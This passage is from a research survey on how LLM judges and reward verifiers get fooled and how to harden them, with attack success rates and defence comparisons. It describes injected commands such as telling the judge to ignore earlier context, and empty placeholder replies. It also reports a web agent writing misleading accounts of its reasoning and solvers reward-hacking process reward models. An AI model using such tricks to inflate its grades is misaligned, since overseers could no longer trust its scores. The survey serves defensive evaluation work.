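The comparison is approximate because Huang and colleagues tested chat versions of the Qwen models rather than the exact models DeepSeek started from. It still suggests training a model to reason helped against these patterns. Similarly, o1 accepted fewer empty replies than GPT-4o on all five of Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks.

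The advantage doesn't extend to every attack. In RobustJudge's scoring test, seven attacks succeeded against the reasoning model gpt-oss-120B 92.1% of the time on average. The worst was a command to ignore the earlier context, which produced an average gain of 0.86, or about 8.6 points out of 10 if the answer's quality didn't change. DeepSeek-R1 showed no consistent advantage either.

Irrelevant material also distracts reasoning models when they solve problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading passage in the questions. The passage reduced accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points, whether or not the models reasoned by default. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes models that changed their answer when challenged, even though their written reasoning still supported the original one.

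### No family was robust throughout

RobustJudge compared ten judges under the same seven attacks. General-purpose models and models trained specifically to judge had almost the same average attack success rate, 75.6% and 75.5%. However, attacks raised the specialised judges' scores about twice as much on average (0.28 against 0.13).

Attacks succeeded least often against JudgeLM-13B, averaging 62.3%, compared with 76.7% for the 7B version. But the success rate of individual attacks on the 13B model ranged from 26.7% to 95.8%, so an attacker who found the right method would nearly always succeed. GPT-4o had the smallest average gain, although attacks against it succeeded 71.3% of the time, counting any gain above zero as a success.

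The order of the families also depends on the prompt. In RobustJudge's paired translation test, the average attack success rates over three attacks were:

| Judge | Vanilla prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Google Vertex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 15.4% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% | 1.1% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 61.7% | 44.3% |

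Mistral came last with every prompt, but Llama came first with one and a distant third with another. A ranking based on a single prompt could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

Results for other families are just as inconsistent. Gupta and Joshi note that the strings found in *AdvJudge-Zero* worked better against Llama-based judges than against Qwen- and Gemma-based ones. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, however, Gemma 3 4B was the most vulnerable of five judges under three of four attacks.

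Judges from different model families can also share a weakness. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that wrote confident, misleading accounts of its reasoning. As judges, GLM-4.1V overestimated the agent's success rate by 19.6 percentage points and GPT-4o by 22.9.

### Older and newer models

Sun and colleagues' test of flawed solutions with correct final answers shows the clearest improvement over time. On the same items, Claude Fable 5 noticed more than three times as many flaws as o1, with GPT 5 in between.

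RobustJudge, by contrast, reports that attacks succeeded against GPT-5 about 12 percentage points more often than against the older GPT-4o, with a larger average gain. GPT-5 also followed Lee and colleagues' false answer keys far more closely than GPT-4o did, which is an improvement only if the key can be trusted.

Tests of 2026 models also show that a recent release can still have a weakness found in older models. Of the two Qwen models that Lyu and colleagues tested, only Qwen3.6-35B-A3B readily accepted the curly bracket. It has more total parameters than Qwen3.8-27B but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token (the "A3B" in its name). The models also come from different releases, so the comparison can't show whether size, design or training made the difference. Developers generally don't publish the sizes of the leading commercial models, so testers can compare versions but can't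 measure the effect of scale.

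## Hardening a verifier and testing it again

A larger or newer model can have the same weakness as the one it replaces, so a developer often has to change how the verifier works instead. Changing the prompt takes the fewest resources. Extra checks require more model calls, and further training usually takes the most resources.

### Removing the question and adding written reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested two changes to the verifier's setup, using their ten empty replies. The first removed the question, so the verifier saw only the reply and the reference answer. The second had the verifier reason in writing five times and took the majority verdict. The table gives average false acceptance rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

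| Benchmark | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and vote | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many school and university subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 34.6% |
| Open-ended reasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% | 15.2% | 2.3% | 23.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% |
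| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 6.1% | 51.6% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Removing the question from the verifier's prompt nearly eliminated false acceptance in mathematics, and it requires no extra computation because it shortens the prompt. It was much less effective for the 72B model on open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues recommend it only for mathematics, because in other subjects the question often determines whether two answers mean the same thing. If the reply is "B" and the reference is "Paris", for example, a verifier needs the list of options to match them. The comparison covered only empty replies, so it didn't measure how many correct answers the verifier would reject without the question.

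Written reasoning with voting raised the 7B model's overall average from 12.6% to 40.4%. Voting can make a bad tendency worse. If a verifier accepts a particular reply with probability p each time, and the five verdicts are independent, the majority accepts it with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If the verifier accepts a manipulated reply with probability p on each of five independent votes, the majority accepts it about 16% of the time when p is 0.3 and about 68% when p is 0.6. Voting therefore helps only with replies that the verifier would usually reject anyway. Written reasoning and voting also take more computation, since the verifier writes five explanations instead of one word.

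### Eight defences against manipulated text

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* compares eight defences that leave the judging model unchanged. The judges scored translations, and the attacks were designed to raise the scores.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that still succeed | Normal behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 27.7% | 43.3% |
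| Windowed perplexity filter | Applies the same test to short stretches of text | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Model as detector | Asks a language model whether the answer contains an attack | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenisation | Splits words into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Delimiters | Puts markers around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Sandwich prompt | Repeats the grading instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
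| Added instructions | Warns the judge about embedded commands | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Adapted StruQ | Separates instructions from the answer in a fixed format and filters out reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |

For the first three defences, the last column is the share of harmless answers that got through. For the others, it measures how well the defence preserved the judge's normal scores.

Without any defence, 59.7% of attacks succeeded (66.3% in the comparison for StruQ). Compared with this baseline, delimiters, the sandwich prompt and added instructions gave no protection. Re-tokenisation stopped the most attacks but preserved less than a third of the judge's normal scoring, probably because it breaks up honest answers too. Judging translations may exaggerate this loss, since the judge has to assess the wording itself.

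The paper combines the two columns into one risk score by averaging the percentage of attacks that succeed and the percentage of normal behaviour lost. Of the eight defences, the model detector has the lowest risk, 30.3%. But an undefended judge loses no normal behaviour, so its risk would be half its 59.7% attack success rate, or about 29.9%. By this measure, none of the defences is better than having no defence. A developer who considers a successful attack worse than a blocked honest answer could still reasonably choose the detector, though it requires one more model call per answer.

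These defences look for strange text or embedded commands, so they are unlikely to stop an ordinary word such as "Solution" or a fluent proof with one wrong step.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

A developer can also have the same model review the answer in a new conversation. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* on 30 items (code, documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the originals and then reviewed the altered versions in four ways.

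| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the two preceding columns into one score. The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after correction for several comparisons), but not significantly better than a single review in that session (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper reported an advantage over both. The advantage over a single review disappeared after Song excluded one single-review run because its records might not have been unedited model output.

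The comparison also mixed languages, which could have favoured either side. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, while the program that matched reported problems to planted errors used Korean descriptions.

Checking in a fresh session adds only one session that reads about 5,000 tokens. It should help most when an attacker has altered the model's earlier turn, because the new conversation has no earlier turn for the model to stay consistent with, though Song didn't test that. A fresh session doesn't stop a model from repeating its own mistake, as the medical-image verifiers did even in new conversations. A verifier from another model family is more likely to catch such errors.

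### Rules before a model, and classifiers

When a rule-based program can recognise many correct answers, it can run first and pass only the answers it doesn't recognise to a model. Huang and colleagues found that this hybrid recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. Using it in training raised the solver's best average score by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

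The hybrid recovers correct answers that the rules reject, but it adds no protection against attacks. It accepts an answer if either part does, so its false acceptance rate is

rules' rate + (1 − rules' rate) × model's rate on the wrong answers that the rules reject

When the rules almost never accept a wrong answer, this is nearly the same as the model's own rate. A developer could add a separate rule that rejects replies without a final answer, but Lyu and colleagues' runs showed that such a rule removes only the loopholes it describes.

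Replacing the model with a classifier that gives only a verdict worked better. xVerify-3B resisted nearly all of the attack patterns even though its prompt included the question, perhaps because it writes no reasoning that misleading text could steer. It was also accurate. Among answers that the rules had failed to accept, it accepted 78% of the correct ones, and 90% of all the answers it accepted were correct.

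A classifier gives no explanation for a person to check, and someone has to train it first. A classifier that compares final answers with a reference also can't detect when the reference is wrong or when a faulty argument reaches the right answer.

### Checking against a deliberately false reference

A developer who controls the answer key can test whether the verdict depends on it. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, consider attackers who don't know the right answer and try to get a reply accepted regardless of it. If such an attack works perfectly, replacing the true reference r with a false one, r′, makes no difference:

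P(V(q, a, r) = correct) = P(V(q, a, r′) = correct)

The verifier therefore judges the reply against the true reference and, if it accepts, against a false and unrelated one as well.

| Verdict with the true reference | Verdict with the false reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | Correct answer |
| Correct | Correct | Attack |
| Incorrect | Either | Wrong answer |

For example, a question might ask which city held the 2002 Winter Olympics, with "Salt Lake City" as the true reference and "Penguin" as the false one. An honest answer of "Salt Lake City" matches only the true reference, so it counts as correct. The answer "Denver" fails the check against the true reference. The attack submits a rewording of the question as its answer, "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" If the verifier accepts this answer against both references, the system flags it.

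Liu and colleagues tested seven models on 600 questions from six datasets. Each question came with a correct reply, a wrong reply and a reworded version of the question. The table shows how many attacks and correct replies each model accepted out of 600, with the true reference alone and with both checks.

| Model | Attacks accepted, one check | Attacks accepted, both checks | Correct replies accepted, one check | Correct replies accepted, both checks |
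|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 591 | 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 587 | 568 |
| GPT-4o mini | 589 | 1 | 586 | 571 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 371 | 127 | 541 | 524 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 481 | 15 | 585 | 555 |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | 265 | 534 | 454 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 536 | 121 |

The first column probably exaggerates how easy these models are to fool. The standard prompt includes the instruction "If the user input aligns with the question, output 1", where 1 means correct. A reworded question aligns with the original, so a judge that accepts it may only be following instructions. This would explain why more than 95% of the attacks succeeded against o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only 62% against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

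The second prompt makes the same instruction more explicit by telling the judge to output 1 even for a rephrased question, so it describes the attack it is supposed to expose. The high detection rates show that strong models can recognise a paraphrase when told to, but they are weak evidence that the method would detect other attacks. In a fairer test, both prompts would tell the judge to check only whether the reply matches the reference.

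The method also depends on the judge following a false reference. Qwen2.5-72B accepted most true answers even when Lee and colleagues' false keys contradicted them. With a judge like that, many honest replies would pass both checks and count as attacks. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by stating in the prompt that the false answer is "absolutely and unquestionably" right. GPT-4o flagged only 19 of its 600 correct replies, while Llama 3.1 8B flagged 375.

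Some empty replies might pass too. If a verifier ignores the reply, solves the question itself and compares its own result with the reference, it will accept an empty reply such as "Solution" with the true reference and reject it with the false one. The empty reply then counts as correct under the decision table. The check should work better when the verifier copies the reference into the reply, as it did with the curly bracket, because it could copy a false reference too.

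The method adds one verdict for each accepted reply. It requires a reference, and it gives no protection if the "true" reference is false.

### Testing one visible difference

MirageCheck, which Jin and colleagues designed for questions about medical images, rechecks only the answers that a model has already accepted. Suppose a model says that a scan shows two nodules and then approves its own answer. The recheck has three stages:

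1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. If it now says three, it turns the disagreement into a neutral request to count the nodules.
2. **Measure.** In a new conversation, the model sees only the image and this request, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** The model receives the recorded observation with both answers in random order and decides which one the observation supports.

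The system keeps the original acceptance only if the observation supports the first answer. The second answer serves to identify what the model should look for and doesn't count as a vote against the first. Simply solving the question again and comparing the answers raised the average false acceptance rate to 89.6%, because the model often repeated its mistake.

The paper reports that MirageCheck reduced false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the strongest existing method, in which the model describes the image before seeing the answer. Its results table shows a larger reduction of 19.4 points (from 58.9% to 39.5%). Compared with ordinary self-verification, the reduction was about 33 points.

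Part of this gain comes from rejecting more answers, both correct and wrong. Average balanced accuracy rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%. Together with the false acceptance rates, these figures imply that the share of correct answers rejected rose from about 16% to 38%. On one dataset, MedXpert-QA, MirageCheck accepted about 46% of correct answers and 42% of wrong ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

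MirageCheck also prevented the loss of accuracy over five rounds of self-correction, keeping the average at about 41%. It requires several more model calls for each accepted answer. All of these tests used the models' natural errors. Someone who can alter the image could corrupt the observation, and the later stages would then rely on false evidence.

### Training on wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues trained verifiers, called Master-RM, to reject empty replies. They started with 160,000 existing examples of verdicts on solutions and sampled 20,000 of the questions. GPT-4o mini wrote a new solution to each, and the researchers kept only the first sentence, which usually restated the task without solving it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original examples, and trained Qwen2.5 models on the combined set.

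Multi-sub RM is a useful comparison for the 7B version because it uses the same base model and prompt but was trained on only the original 160,000 examples.

| Verifier | Average false acceptance | Worst false acceptance | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |
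| Master-RM 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% |

Ordinary training in verification had already removed most of the weakness. The 20,000 fragments made the largest difference in the worst case and had little effect on accuracy. The main extra work is fine-tuning, since Master-RM runs like any other model of its size. However, the fragments do not train the model to handle plausible wrong answers, false references or errors in the middle of a long solution.

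A fixed set of errors can also become too easy for a verifier. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained an attacker and a verifier together. The attacker, which they call the generator, tries to corrupt one correct step of a solution, and the verifier, a process reward model, judges the result.

| Edited step | Verdict | Generator's reward | Verifier's reward |
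|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Accepts | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Rejects | −1 | −1 |

As the verifier learns to catch obvious mistakes, only subtler ones still earn the generator a reward. Half of the verifier's training steps were correct, and the other half came from current and earlier generators so that the verifier would still catch old errors. A program labelled the edited steps by comparing them with a reference solution, which avoided human labelling but could have mislabelled some unusual valid steps.

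Juneja and colleagues report that solvers guided by the new verifier were 3.4 points more accurate on average than those guided by the strongest earlier process reward model. A plain average of the scores in their table puts the gain at about 2.3 points. The table lists the earlier method's average with one solver as 72.6%, but its five scores with that solver average 79.9%, so an error may have inflated the reported gain.

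A training run provides better evidence of robustness. The solver, Gemma 3 12B, improved from 76.8% to 86.8% accuracy on a set of MATH problems when the verifier supplied its rewards, compared with 80.0% when only correct final answers earned a reward. Tiwari and colleagues' solvers, by contrast, had earned high rewards from process reward models while solving almost nothing. The two experiments used different solvers and problems, so comparing them doesn't prove that adversarial training explains the better result.

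Training two models against each other takes more computation than training on a fixed dataset, though the finished verifier is no slower to run. The verifier still accepted solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions, such as one that used a convergence test for alternating series on a series that didn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect their generator rarely produced such errors. Their main results measure solver accuracy, not how often a deliberate attack succeeds.

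### The retest

The retest repeats the original tests on the same frozen answers, then adds kinds of tampering that the developer didn't use to build the defence. The ten empty replies weren't in Master-RM's training data, but several resemble the first-sentence fragments that were. A harder test would include solutions that stop just before the answer, like those that General-Verifier failed on.

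Developers can also search for new phrases automatically. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar to the English phrases that had already worked. Six of the phrases they found fooled GPT-4o on 26.3% of grade-school problems on average, and one fooled it on 50.0%. They report this test only for GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether Master-RM would reject the new phrases.

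The next attacker should know how the defence works. Against a perplexity filter, the attacker should search for fluent text, and against a false-reference check, the attacker should try replies that pass only when the reference is plausible. If the verifier will assign rewards, the tester should also train a solver against it and check the solver's answers with a separate, trusted method.

Even when no attacks succeed, the result needs a margin of error. If none of 200 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That rate may be acceptable for an exam, but a solver that writes hundreds of replies per training step will find a weakness of that size more quickly.

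Finally, the tester measures the false rejection rate again, including on valid solutions in unusual forms. Without this step, Llama 3.1 8B with the false-reference check would look like a success, even though it accepted only 121 of 600 correct replies.

A higher false rejection rate can be worth accepting if the system can try again. With MirageCheck's average error rates and a solver that is right 41.2% of the time, about 52% of accepted answers would be correct, up from 45% with ordinary self-verification. The solver would need about two attempts for each accepted answer instead of 1.3.
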